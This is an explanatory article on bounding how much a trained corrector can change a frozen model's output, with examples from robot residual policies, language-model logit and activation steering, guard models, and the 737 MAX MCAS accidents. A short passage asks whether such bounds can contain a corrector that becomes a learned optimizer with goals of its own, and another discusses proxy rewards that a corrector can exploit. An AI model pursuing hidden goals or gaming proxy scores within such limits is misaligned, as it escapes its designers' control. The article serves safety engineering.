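# Limiting the authority of a corrective module over a frozen AI model

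## What a corrective module is and what limiting it means

A corrective module is a small trained component added to a larger AI model to change, select or block its output. The larger model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Designers usually also limit how much the module may change the larger model's output.

Some of the plainest examples come from robotics. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu et al., 2024) starts with a neural network that learned to stack one cube on another in simulation by imitating 1,000 demonstrations. At every time step, this network takes the state of the robot arm as input and outputs an action, which consists of a small movement of the gripper and a command to its fingers. A second, small network takes the same state and outputs a correction. The program adds the correction to the action, and the arm carries out the sum.

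The correction cannot be large. The small network's output passes through the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and the program multiplies the result by a constant, α. Yuan and colleagues set α to 0.03 for cube stacking. The commands also run from −1 to 1, so the small network can shift each of them by at most 3% of a full-strength command, whatever it has learned.

The network that learned from demonstrations is the *base model*. It is *frozen*, which means its weights stay fixed while the small network trains and while the robot works. The small network is the *corrector*. Its *authority* is the largest change the design lets it make, whether in size, direction, frequency or choice of outputs. The *correction bound* is the number or rule that sets this authority, in this case 0.03. The cube-stacking base model has only about a million weights, but the same arrangement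 can also be used with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands and can have billions of weights.

### Policies, rewards and two kinds of training

A policy is a rule that maps each state of the world to an action. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, one of two groups that proposed learned corrections for robots at about the same time, give the standard set-up. In state $s$ the robot takes action $a$ and receives a reward $R(s,a)$, a number that scores the step. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy $\pi$ that makes the expected total

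$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

as large as possible, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Rewards in robotics are often sparse. In one of their tasks the robot earns 1 when the block lies within a small radius of the target and 0 otherwise.

Supervised training uses examples that pair an input with the desired output, and adjusts the weights until the network gives those outputs a high probability. The cube-stacking base model learned this way from the demonstrations, while its corrector learned by reinforcement, using trial and error and a signal of success or failure.

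Silver and colleagues write the combined policy as $\pi(s) + f_\theta(s)$, the base action plus a learned correction. A module that adds such a correction is called a *residual policy*. They set its last layer to zero before training so that the combined policy initially behaves exactly like the base policy. They also point out that a fixed base policy can be treated as part of the robot's environment, with the correction as the action, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies without modification.

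### Four places to attach a corrector

The first place a corrective module can apply its correction is the robot's action. The cube stacker is one example, and *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes another, recent one. A frozen vision-language-action model keeps proposing actions, and a lightweight residual policy learns bounded corrections to them from demonstrations and from practice the robot does on its own.

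A corrector can also work on text. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each choice it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\ell_{y'}}}$$

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, intervene just before the model chooses each token. Their corrector is a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, which the decoding software adds to the logits at every step. The list is the same for every prompt, so it can make a phrase more or less common but cannot express an instruction such as "do this only when the user asks about medicine".

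In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a separate language model to correct the base model's answer after it is complete. The corrector reads the user's question and the answer, then writes a corrected answer. Its training starts with examples where the right output is the original answer, so it learns to copy before it learns to revise. This gives it a tendency to copy, but nothing in the design prevents it from replacing the whole answer.

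The third place is inside the base model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that maintain a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that this vector is called the residual stream because each layer adds to it rather than replacing it. The vector's values at a given layer are the residual-stream activations, and the model computes its next token from them. Because each layer adds to the vector, a change at one layer carries forward to all later layers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) presents this as the basis of steering.

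An engineer can steer a model by adding a fixed direction $v$, the *steering vector*, to the activation $h$ at a chosen layer, scaled by $\alpha$: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. A common way to compute $v$, which *VIAS* (2026) uses for organisational values, is to take the difference between the average activations on responses that comply with a value and on responses that do not. An *activation cap* intervenes less often. The one in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) acts on the activation's component along a direction associated with the model's default assistant persona, and raises that component to a set threshold only when it is below it.

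Finally, a corrector can be a *gate*, which decides when and how strongly a correction takes effect. The simplest gates let an output through or stop it. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, propose two for robots: a decision gate that screens plans and sends rejected ones back for replanning, and an action gate that keeps motor commands within physical safety constraints. They want both because a filter on motor commands cannot infer that a particular way of handing over a knife is dangerous, and a system that reasons about meaning is too slow to prevent a collision. The counterpart for language models is a *guard model*, a classifier that reads prompts or outputs and allows, blocks or redirects them.

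One popular add-on fits none of these places neatly. A low-rank adapter leaves the stored weights alone but changes the weights that the model effectively computes with. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) gives the usual formula,

$$W = W_{\text{frozen}} + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow trained matrices and $r$, the rank, is the width they share. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, $W_{\text{frozen}}$ has about 16.8 million entries, and an adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000.

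### Why designers freeze the base model

The most common reason for freezing the model is the amount of compute needed to retrain it. Reinforcement learning with a sparse reward needs many updates, and each update to a large model takes a lot of compute. Some models also cannot be trained this way. One of the base policies that Yuan and colleagues used sorts actions into clusters, and no gradient (the quantity that shows training which way to move each weight) can pass through that step. The corrector avoids this problem because its gradient does not depend on the base policy's internals.

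People who want to change a model's behaviour often do not have its weights. Cohen and colleagues note that many organisations can reach a language model only through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving outputs, perhaps with a few controls over decoding. A corrector that needs only those outputs still works, and it may be reusable. Ji and colleagues, for example, train Aligner once and then attach it to different base models.

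Retraining a capable model to fix one fault can also disturb abilities that nobody meant to change. If the base policy is frozen, a correction of zero recovers the original action exactly, as *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) notes for a robot hand. For a robot already in use, retraining may not be possible. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) considers machines whose motors weaken or whose loads change after deployment, when trying new behaviour could be unsafe and data and computing power are limited.

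Freezing the model preserves its old behaviour so that it can be restored by turning the corrector off. But while the corrector is active, the combined system's behaviour is what matters, and freezing the model guarantees nothing about that.

### Why designers limit the corrector

A corrector learns from signals that only approximate what its designers want. *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must grasp a wrench, fit it onto a nut and turn it. If the reward for grasping is 1 whenever the wrench is in the right position, a weak grasp gets the same reward as a firm one, and the wrench may then shift during insertion. That reward is a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for the real aim of tightening the nut. Limiting the corrector only restricts how far it can depart from the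 base policy to raise the score, and doesn't fix the score itself.

The limit also helps during training. A new corrector's output is more or less random, and in a precise task, sizable random movements make every attempt fail, so the corrector has no successes to learn from. Small corrections keep the robot close to what the base policy already does fairly well.

Bounding the correction assumes that the base model is nearly right. Yuan and colleagues defend this assumption for imitation learning, where failures typically come from small errors that build up until the robot reaches a state its demonstrations never covered, and where a slight, timely adjustment can bring it back. The assumption does not always hold. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) argues that when a policy has seen only a few demonstrations, the best action may lie so far from the base proposal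 that a bounded correction cannot reach it. Its alternative is a network that takes the base proposal as an input and outputs the final action itself, without restricting that action to a fixed neighbourhood around the proposal.

### Authority in flight control

The word "authority" comes from control engineering. The glossary of the textbook *Flight Control Systems* defines an authority limit as the "permissible maximum amplitude of a signal or physical parameter". In most US Army helicopters of the time, according to *Piloted Simulator Investigation of Techniques to Achieve Attitude Command Response* (Key and Heffley, 2002), a fast actuator stabilised the aircraft by adding its own inputs to the pilot's. Its authority was limited to about ±10% of the stick's travel, so that if it failed and jammed at one end of its range, the pilot would still have 90% of the control to counteract it. Designers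 can also limit the speed of a correction. A second actuator in these helicopters, used for trim, could move the controls through their full range, but only at about 10% of that range per second.

Jayasinghe and colleagues apply the term to learned correctors. Their requirements for a corrector on a working robot include "bounded authority" and "default inactivity". They multiply each correction by a gain that has a fixed maximum and decays towards zero unless the robot's performance has dropped for some time.

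The 10% limit in helicopters makes sense because a pilot controls the other 90%, notices a fault and counteracts it. A frozen base model does this less reliably. A robot policy that reads the new state at each step may steer against a bad correction if its training covered such states. There is less assurance that a language model will recover from a token that a corrector forced on it, because it continues from the text it has.

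### Parameter count, correction size and behavioural effect

People call a corrector "small" when it has few parameters (trained numbers), when each of its corrections is small, or when it changes the combined system's behavior only a little. These senses are easy to confuse, but none implies another.

A corrective module's parameter count does not determine how large its corrections can be. The logit corrector of Cohen and colleagues has only one parameter per vocabulary token, while its base model has billions, but a large enough value in one entry would make the model write the same token over and over. Similarly, a low-rank adapter's rank restricts the form of the change to the weights but not its size. Conversely, a corrector with a billion parameters could shift each command by at most 0.03 if its output were bounded at 0.03.

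The size of a correction is a poor guide to its *behavioural effect*, which is how much the combined system's behaviour changes. Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 148. This raises a token with a probability of 1% to 60%, but leaves a token with a probability of one in a million below one in five thousand. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that scaling a steering vector fixes the size of the push, but the effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to and on what the remaining layers compute from the result. A gate makes only a yes-or-no decision, but that decision determines whether the system gives a full answer or none.

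Corrections can also add up over time. An episode of cube stacking lasts up to 200 steps, and each action moves the gripper relative to its current position. If a corrector pushed in the same direction at every step and the base policy did nothing to counter it, the corrections could total 200 × 0.03 = 6, or six full-strength movements.

One example of this accumulation comes from the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US aviation regulator reviewed after two fatal crashes (FAA, 2020). An automatic function, MCAS, lowered the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its current position. One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and whenever the pilots used and released their trim switch, it reset and issued another command five seconds later. Several commands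 together could move the stabiliser so far that the crew could not compensate with the elevator, the control surface they had left. MCAS was conventional software, but a learned corrector would have the same weakness if each step were bounded and the total were not. Boeing's revised version compares two sensors, acts once per event and stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft.

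Limiting a corrector therefore raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether adding the corrector makes the combined system safer than the base model alone. A tight bound can work against this. If a base policy drives an arm at full strength towards someone's hand, a correction of 0.03 leaves 97% of the command in place. The second is whether the limit keeps the corrector from pursuing a goal of its own if training turns it into a *learned optimizer*, a network that itself searches or plans for outcomes that score well on some internal goal. A tight bound seems more helpful here, although 200 small corrections in one direction can still move a gripper a long way.

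## How a correction can be bounded and what each bound guarantees

A correction bound can apply to the numbers added to a motor command, to the scores of individual tokens, or to the set of options the system chooses from. Each kind gives an exact guarantee about a single step. The outcome of a whole task also depends on how the base model and the environment respond to small changes, so a bound that keeps one system safe can be useless in another.

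### Limits on an added action

The cube stacker squashes each coordinate of the correction to $r = \alpha \tanh(u)$, where $u$ is the small network's output, so $r$ lies in $(-\alpha, \alpha)$. Yuan and colleagues found that the choice of $\alpha$ can be crucial in tasks that need precision. The slope of this function, $\alpha(1-\tanh^2 u)$, falls to 2% of its maximum when $r$ is at 99% of the limit. A corrector that has learned to make corrections near the limit therefore gets only a weak training signal to make them smaller.

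This limit covers each coordinate separately. One of the robots in *Policy Decorator* is a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. If all 24 coordinates shift by α, the correction vector has a length of √24 × α, or about 4.9α. A designer who cares about the total length can clip the norm instead:

$$r = u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|u\|}\right)$$

Norm clipping shortens any correction longer than ε to length ε and keeps its direction. Clipping each coordinate separately can change the direction. For example, with a limit of 0.03, coordinate clipping turns the correction (0.30, 0.03), which lies almost entirely along the first axis, into the diagonal vector (0.03, 0.03). Norm clipping with the same limit gives about (0.030, 0.003).

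Some correctors keep learning while the robot works, and then nobody can inspect the final network in advance. Jayasinghe and colleagues deal with this by capping every factor that goes into the correction. Their correction is a gain times a weight matrix times a vector of features computed from the joints' motion, so its length obeys

$$\|r\| \le g_{\max} \, W_{\max} \, \Phi_{\max}$$

whatever fault the robot develops. The weight matrix is the sum of a fast-learning part and a slow-learning part, and $W_{\max}$ has to cap that sum. Capping each part separately would double the bound.

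Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Appearance Shifts*, give the general form of these guarantees, the residual drift bound. Their corrector $r_\theta$ reads the action $a_0$ proposed by a frozen vision-language-action model, together with a representation $z$ of the instruction, and the robot executes $a = a_0 + \lambda r_\theta(a_0, z)$. Suppose that $\|r_\theta\| \le \varepsilon$. Then

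$$\|a - a_0\| = \|\lambda r_\theta(a_0, z)\| = \lambda \|r_\theta(a_0, z)\| \le \lambda\varepsilon.$$

The proof is one line because the result is limited. It assumes that the corrector's output is no larger than ε, but the formula for the action doesn't enforce this. A designer has to squash or clip the output, or measure its size in tests and hope it stays the same elsewhere. The bound also only compares two actions in the same state. After the first correction, the robot may be in a state the base model alone would never have reached, and the bound no longer relates the robot's path to the base model's.

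The same paper shows how much a corrector can change within such a bound. When the instruction was changed from milk to orange juice, the frozen model still delivered the milk in 180 of 200 simulated episodes. With the corrector, it never did. Across four such object swaps, success at the new task rose from 2.3% to 68.5%. This was the intended effect, but a corrector that can redirect a robot from the wrong object to the right one could presumably also do the reverse.

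A designer can also blend the base action $a_0$ with an alternative $a_1$. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the robot executes $(1-w)a_0 + w a_1$, which differs from the base action by exactly $w\|a_1 - a_0\|$. Because this bound is a share of the distance between the two proposals, the correction is small in absolute terms only if they are close. Liu and colleagues use blending to handle changes in lighting and style. Their $a_1$ is the frozen model's action on an image with the background toned down, so the result lies on the line between two of the model's own proposals. The blended action can still be bad. For example, if one proposal passes a post on the left and the other passes it on the right, an action halfway between them hits the post.

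### From one step to a whole task

A simple system shows how bounded steps add up. Let $x(t)$ be the distance between the robot and the path it would have followed without the corrector, starting at 0, and let

$$x(t+1) = c\,x(t) + r(t), \qquad |r(t)| \le 0.05.$$

The number $c$ is the share of a deviation that remains one step later, once the base policy and the physics have had their effect. Writing out the steps gives

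$$x(T) = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} c^{\,T-1-k}\, r(k), \qquad |x(T)| \le 0.05\,\frac{1-c^T}{1-c},$$

or $0.05\,T$ when $c = 1$. A corrector reaches this maximum by pushing at full strength in one direction throughout.

| Share of a deviation left after one step | Largest drift after 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| c = 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| c = 1.02 | 4.2 | 15.6 | 129 |

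When $c$ is 0.9, the system removes a tenth of any deviation at every step, and the drift never exceeds 0.5. This holds for every corrector that respects the limit, including one that plans its pushes. When $c$ is 1, deviations persist, as they do for a gripper that moves relative to its current position under a base policy that ignores the error. When $c$ is 1.02, deviations grow by 2% at each step, as with a tall load that tips faster the further it leans. The per-step limit is 0.05 in all three rows. To hold the drift to 0.5 after 200 steps in the last row, a designer would have to cut the limit to about 0.0002, which would leave the corrector unable to do much.

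The direction of the pushes matters as much as their number. With $c = 1$, 200 pushes of 0.05 typically add up to about 0.7 if their directions are random, and to 10 if they all point the same way. *Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training, where the cap limits how much each update changes a policy. In one setting every update hit the cap, so the total drift depended only on the number and direction of the updates. Adding an anchor, which penalizes distance from the starting policy, made the proposed updates smaller. On a simulated kitchen task the typical proposal fell from 0.064 to 0.008, below the cap of 0.01, and the cap then took effect in only 11% of episodes. An anchor has much the same role in training as a value of $c$ below 1 has in the example.

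A base policy trained on stable demonstrations need not have $c$ below 1, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. Even in systems where disturbances die away quickly, both when left alone and under the expert's control, a smooth, deterministic imitator can make larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two systems, each with an expert whose policy would destabilise the other system. The demonstrations are consistent with both systems, so any imitator that copies the expert well destabilises one of them. In their simulation of such a system, plain imitation eventually did worse than sending no commands.

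Their theorem is about imitation errors, and a learned correction is a different kind of disturbance. But residual correctors are often added to imitation policies of this sort, and there is no reason to expect a policy that amplifies its own small errors to damp those introduced by a corrector. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and predicting several actions at once reduced it in the simulation. So $c$ should be measured for the particular robot and base policy, and it may change from state to state.

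A designer can bound the outcome by tracking cost as it accumulates. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) does this for a robot that learns while it works and has a trusted earlier policy in reserve. Before each step, the program adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of handing over to the trusted policy now. If the sum would exceed a budget $d$, the trusted policy takes over and stays in control. The expected total cost then remains below $d$ whether or not the handover happens. The guarantee depends on an estimated model of how the world responds, and it fails if the true response lies outside the range the model allows. It also requires a fallback policy that can take over from wherever the robot is without exceeding the budget. A limit on the size of each correction needs neither the model nor the fallback, but it does not bound total cost.

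### Limits on token scores

For a language model, the analogous bound limits how far the corrector may shift each logit. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) uses such a bound so that a model can write artificial medical notes that resemble real ones without revealing anyone's details. For each token, the method computes the logits with and without a private note in the prompt, clips the difference to the range from −C to C, and adds the result to the logits computed without the note. As C shrinks to zero, the output becomes that of the model without private information. An earlier method clipped the logits themselves, so a small C made all tokens about equally likely and produced gibberish. In the medical data, clipping the difference at about 1 left more than 95% of the vocabulary untouched, while clipping the logits required a limit of about 8 to do the same.

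What a shift limit guarantees follows from the softmax formula. Let the corrector add $\delta_y$ to the logit of token $y$, with $|\delta_y| \le b$, and take any set $A$ of tokens. Writing $p$ for the old probabilities and $p'$ for the new ones,

$$\frac{p'(A)}{1-p'(A)} = \frac{\sum_{y \in A} e^{\ell_y + \delta_y}}{\sum_{y \notin A} e^{\ell_y + \delta_y}} \le \frac{e^{b}\sum_{y \in A} e^{\ell_y}}{e^{-b}\sum_{y \notin A} e^{\ell_y}} = e^{2b}\,\frac{p(A)}{1-p(A)}.$$

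Swapping the signs gives the matching lower bound. Shifts of at most $b$ can therefore multiply or divide the odds of any set $A$ of tokens by at most $e^{2b}$. The exponent is $2b$ because the corrector can raise the logits of the tokens in $A$ by $b$ while lowering all the others by $b$.

Suppose the base model gives a harmful option a probability of 0.9 and the designer wants the corrector to be able to cut this to 0.001 in one step. The odds have to fall from 9 to 1 in favour to 999 to 1 against, a factor of 8,991, so the log-odds have to fall by ln 8,991, or about 9.10. If the corrector can lower the harmful option's logit and raise all the others, $b$ has to be half of this, about 4.55. If it can move only the harmful option's logit, it has to lower that logit by the full 9.10. This follows from a formula in *RATIO* (2026), a method for repairing compressed models, which gives the required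 shift of a single logit as the difference between the old and new log-odds.

For small shifts, a bound on probabilities is easier to read than one on odds. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that reweight tokens by an estimated safety score, and works out how much errors in the score can distort the result. Its algebra applies to any logit shifts of at most $b$, and implies that no set of tokens can gain or lose more than $\tanh(b/2)$ in probability. This limit is 5 percentage points for $b = 0.1$, 46 for $b = 1$ and 98 for $b = 4.55$.

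A limit of five percentage points per token still allows large changes over a long sequence, because a sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With $b = 0.1$, each token's probability can change by a factor of at most $e^{0.2}$, so the probability of a 100-token sequence can change by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Only sequences made of unlikely tokens come near this limit. A token's probability of 0.9 can rise by less than 2%, so a sequence of 100 such tokens becomes at most about six times as likely.

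The effect on a whole class of answers lies between these extremes. It can be measured by the KL divergence, which Cohen and colleagues also use. This expresses in nats how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it adds up over tokens. With a single private note and ordinary sampling, the theorem of Vinod and colleagues implies a divergence of at most $TC^2/2$ for a text of $T$ tokens. For 100 tokens and a limit of $C = 0.1$, this is 0.5 nats, which still allows the probability of a class of answers to rise from 1% to about 22%. To hold the total constant, Vinod and colleagues tighten the limit in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a text 100 times as long needs a limit one tenth as large.

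### Choosing only among the base model's candidates

A corrector can also be limited to choosing among tokens that the base model proposes. Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to estimate, for each possible next token, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the base model continues from there. The software draws candidate tokens from the base model and takes the first whose estimate is at least a threshold $c$. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the highest estimate.

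If a corrector must choose from $K$ independent draws from the base model, it can output a token with probability $p$ only when that token is drawn, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, never more than $Kp$. With 20 draws, a token with probability 0.001 appears about 2% of the time, so even a selector that always picks it when available can't output it more often than that. The limit comes from the number of draws, because softmax gives every token some probability, and merely requiring that the base model could have written a token excludes nothing. The same bound applies to best-of-n sampling, which selects among whole answers. A fixed shortlist gives a weaker guarantee. If the selector can choose any of the 50 most likely tokens and one of them has probability 0.001, it can choose that token every time.

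### The same authority repairs and damages

Most of these limits are symmetric, so a limit that permits a correction also permits its opposite. A robot corrector that can remove an error of 0.03 can also add one that large. The logit limit of 4.55 that lets a corrector cut a harmful option from 0.9 to 0.001 also lets a faulty corrector raise one from 0.001 to 0.9. Tightening the limit reduces both the good and the harm a corrector can do. A symmetric bound caps the damage, but whether the corrector does more good than harm depends on how well it judges each case.

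The safer the base model, the better that judgement has to be, because the corrector has fewer prompts where it can help and more where it can do harm. Suppose a model gives the harmful option a probability of 0.9 on 1% of prompts and 0.001 on the rest. If a corrector lowers the probability to 0.001 on all of the bad prompts but raises it to 0.9 on just over 1% of the good ones, the total harm stays the same.

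### What a one-sided limit changes

A one-sided limit lets the corrector push only in the direction its designers consider safe. Filtering tokens by their safety estimates is an example, since the filter only removes options. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the estimates are exactly right, filtering never lowers the probability of a safe answer, from every point the filtered model can reach. The filter removes every token whose value is below a threshold and keeps the rest, so the average value of the remaining tokens is at least as high as the average over all of them. No symmetric limit comes with a guarantee like this.

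A corrector that may only lower logits can still raise a token's probability. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) relies on the fact that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lowering every token's logit except one by 9.10 therefore has the same effect as raising that one by 9.10. If the corrector may lower logits by up to 9.10, it can still take a harmful option from a probability of 0.001 to 0.9.

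Even when used as intended, the rule can raise the probability of options nobody meant to favor. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026), whose method lowers the probability of repeated tokens, gives the factor by which the probabilities of all other tokens grow, which is their total probability after the correction divided by their total before it. Cutting an option from 0.9 to 0.001 multiplies the rest by 0.999/0.1, or about 10, so a second harmful option with a probability of 0.05 rises to almost 0.5.

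Limiting how much probability the corrector may remove works better than a symmetric limit on logit changes. If the corrector may remove at most 90% of the probability, the surviving tokens can become at most ten times as likely. It can then delete a harmful token with probability 0.9, but a faulty corrector can raise a harmful token from 0.001 to only 0.01. A symmetric logit limit loose enough for nearly the same repair would let a faulty corrector raise that token to 0.9. The advantage shrinks over several tokens, since three such steps in a row can multiply the probability of a short sequence by 1,000. The strictest version sends all of the removed probability to one fixed output, such as a refusal. No other output can then become more likely, so if the fixed output is a refusal, the worst a faulty corrector can do is refuse everything.

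Unnecessary refusals and rewrites have a cost, and Einbinder and colleagues bound how often their filter causes them. Let $p$ be the probability that the base model answers a prompt safely. Among answers that would have turned out safe, the share in which the estimate ever drops below the threshold $c$ is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p},$$

averaged over prompts. For $p = 0.95$ this is 5.3% with a threshold of 0.5, and 1.3% with a threshold of 0.2. The proof treats the odds of an unsafe ending as a gambler's stake. Among answers that end safely, this stake behaves like a fair game, and a fair game with a non-negative stake multiplies it by $k$ with a probability of at most $1/k$. Unlike the per-step limits, this one covers the entire answer, however long it is. It also requires exact estimates, so in practice the team sets the threshold by testing it on a separate collection of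 safe answers.

An estimation error of size η can change whether a filter allows a token only if the token's true value is within η of the threshold $c$, so errors do limited damage when few tokens lie near the threshold. In a test on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, 76% of the base model's answers were harmless. The filter raised this to 93.5%, or to between 85% and 92% when random errors were added to its estimates. The same language model labelled the training data and judged the results, which may make the filter look more effective than it is. Systematic errors are also more harmful than random ones, because an estimator that consistently overrates one kind of harmful answer will let it through every time.

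A one-sided limit also requires that the safe direction stay the same. The fault-recovery corrector of Jayasinghe and colleagues suppresses any correction that opposes the base action, so it can only assist. This makes sense when a motor has weakened and the robot needs more of what the base policy already commands. But if the base policy wrongly drives an arm towards someone, the same rule prevents the corrector from braking.

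MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down, which is the safe direction when an aircraft is close to a stall. In the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, it pushed the nose down when the aircraft were not close to a stall. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem, bring the nose up and switch off the trim motors, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The crews instead fought the movements with the control column and the trim switches. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic, according to Fortune's (2020) account of a congressional report on the crashes.

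## Residual policies with a fixed bound on each action

The first learned corrections for robots had no tight bound. Silver and colleagues let the correction be as large as any command the robot accepts. They wrote that the learned part corrects a base policy that is nearly right. When the base policy is poor, its actions are only "hints" that guide exploration, and the learned part has to supply most of the skill. Researchers have since disagreed about how often a base policy is good enough to need only small corrections.

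In one of the six simulated tasks, a robot pushes a block to a target. A hand-written controller does this well when the block's friction coefficient is 1.0, but pushes the block off the table when the coefficient is 0.18. With a learned correction, the robot could do the slippery version after a million simulated steps. A robot trained from scratch with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps never touched the block.

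Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on a real robot arm in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*. The arm had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-written controller moved the gripper towards the gap, and a learned correction handled contact. When the standing blocks were aligned, the controller succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts with or without the correction. When they were misaligned, it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts alone and in 15 of 20 with the correction, which took less than three hours to train. The team wanted a method suited to factories, where the random exploration of reinforcement learning is a safety concern. Starting from a working controller reduces the exploration needed, but it does not limit how far any one exploratory movement can go.

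### The residual decision problem

Besides states, actions and rewards, a reinforcement learning problem has a transition rule $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Silver and colleagues put the frozen policy π inside the transition rule:

$$T^{(\pi)}(s,a,s') = T(s,\ \pi(s)+a,\ s').$$

The action $a$ is now the correction. If the base policy commands 0.40 and the correction is 0.02, the robot carries out 0.42. This works best when the base policy stays frozen, because if it kept learning, the same correction in the same state would have different results over time.

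A bound changes only the set of available actions, which shrinks to corrections between −α and α in each coordinate. Let $J^*(\alpha)$ be the highest expected reward that any corrector can earn within the bound. A larger bound allows every correction that a smaller one allows, so

$$J_{\text{base}} = J^*(0) \le J^*(\alpha_1) \le J^*(\alpha_2) \quad \text{whenever } 0 \le \alpha_1 \le \alpha_2.$$

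Loosening the bound would therefore never reduce the reward of a perfectly trained corrector. When a loose bound lowers success in an experiment, the cause is imperfect training. A tight bound can lower success even with perfect training, because it may exclude the action the robot needs. However, the inequality concerns only reward, and a looser bound also allows more behaviour that the reward does not measure.

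### How Policy Decorator trains its corrector

Yuan and colleagues built their method around the bound. Each training step in Policy Decorator goes as follows:

1. The frozen base policy reads the state and outputs an action.
2. The corrector reads the same state and outputs a bell curve of possible corrections. The program draws one at random and squashes it to between −α and α.
3. With probability ε, the program adds this correction to the base action. Otherwise the robot carries out the base action alone.
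4. The program stores the state, the action, the state that followed and whether the task succeeded.
5. At intervals, the program uses the stored steps to update the corrector and a second network, the *critic*.

The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training shifts the corrector towards corrections with high estimates of $Q$. The critic receives the sum of the base action and the correction as $a$, which worked better in tests than giving it the correction alone or the two separately.

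The probability ε rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps, so the robot relies on the base policy while the corrector is still close to random. The ramp lasted 30,000 steps for inserting a peg and 300,000 for pushing a chair. It is used only during training, unlike designs in which the corrector's authority changes while the robot works.

Because the reward is sparse, the corrector needs some early successes to learn from. Yuan and colleagues therefore limit both the size and the frequency of its exploration.

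They tested the method on eight simulated tasks. In four of them, robots with one or two arms stack a cube, insert a peg with 3 mm of clearance, turn a faucet or push a swivel chair. In the other four, a robot hand opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen or moves a ball. The faucets and chairs differed from those in the demonstrations. They used two kinds of imitation policy as the base. Behavior Transformer picks a cluster of similar actions and then an offset within it, while Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of actions. Diffusion Policy already succeeded more than 99% of the time at stacking cubes and opening doors, so they used it only on the other six tasks.

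Each curve averages ten training runs with different random seeds, each tested on 50 episodes after every 50,000 steps. When the networks received positions and velocities as numbers, the corrector brought both kinds of base policy to near-perfect success on every task tested. It also worked well from camera images.

### Bounds that are too loose or too tight

Yuan and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by training correctors for cube stacking and chair pushing with the bound, the gradual introduction, both, or neither. An unbounded corrector introduced all at once did not improve the base policy enough. The corrector needed the bound to learn well, and the gradual introduction mainly reduced the number of steps it needed.

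The main comparison also supports this. The unbounded method of Johannink and colleagues, applied to the same base policies, improved Diffusion Policy on three of six tasks and did poorly with Behavior Transformer. Yuan and colleagues suspect that Diffusion Policy is robust enough to succeed occasionally despite large random corrections, which gives the corrector some successes to learn from. The unbounded correctors could have learned the same solutions as the bounded ones, but they did not.

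Yuan and colleagues also varied α. Values from 0.03 to 0.1 eventually led to similar success rates on cube stacking, and values from 0.1 to 0.5 did so on chair pushing. An α that was too small could reduce final success, and one that was too large slowed learning. The two ranges overlap only at 0.1, so a bound that suits one task may not suit another. They usually start with a value close to the size of the actions in the demonstrations and make small adjustments. This is a sensible way to get a corrector to learn, but it doesn't account for how much damage a correction of that size could do.

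They also found that only a few critical states need adjustment. A fixed bound gives the corrector the same authority in every state, including those that need no adjustment.

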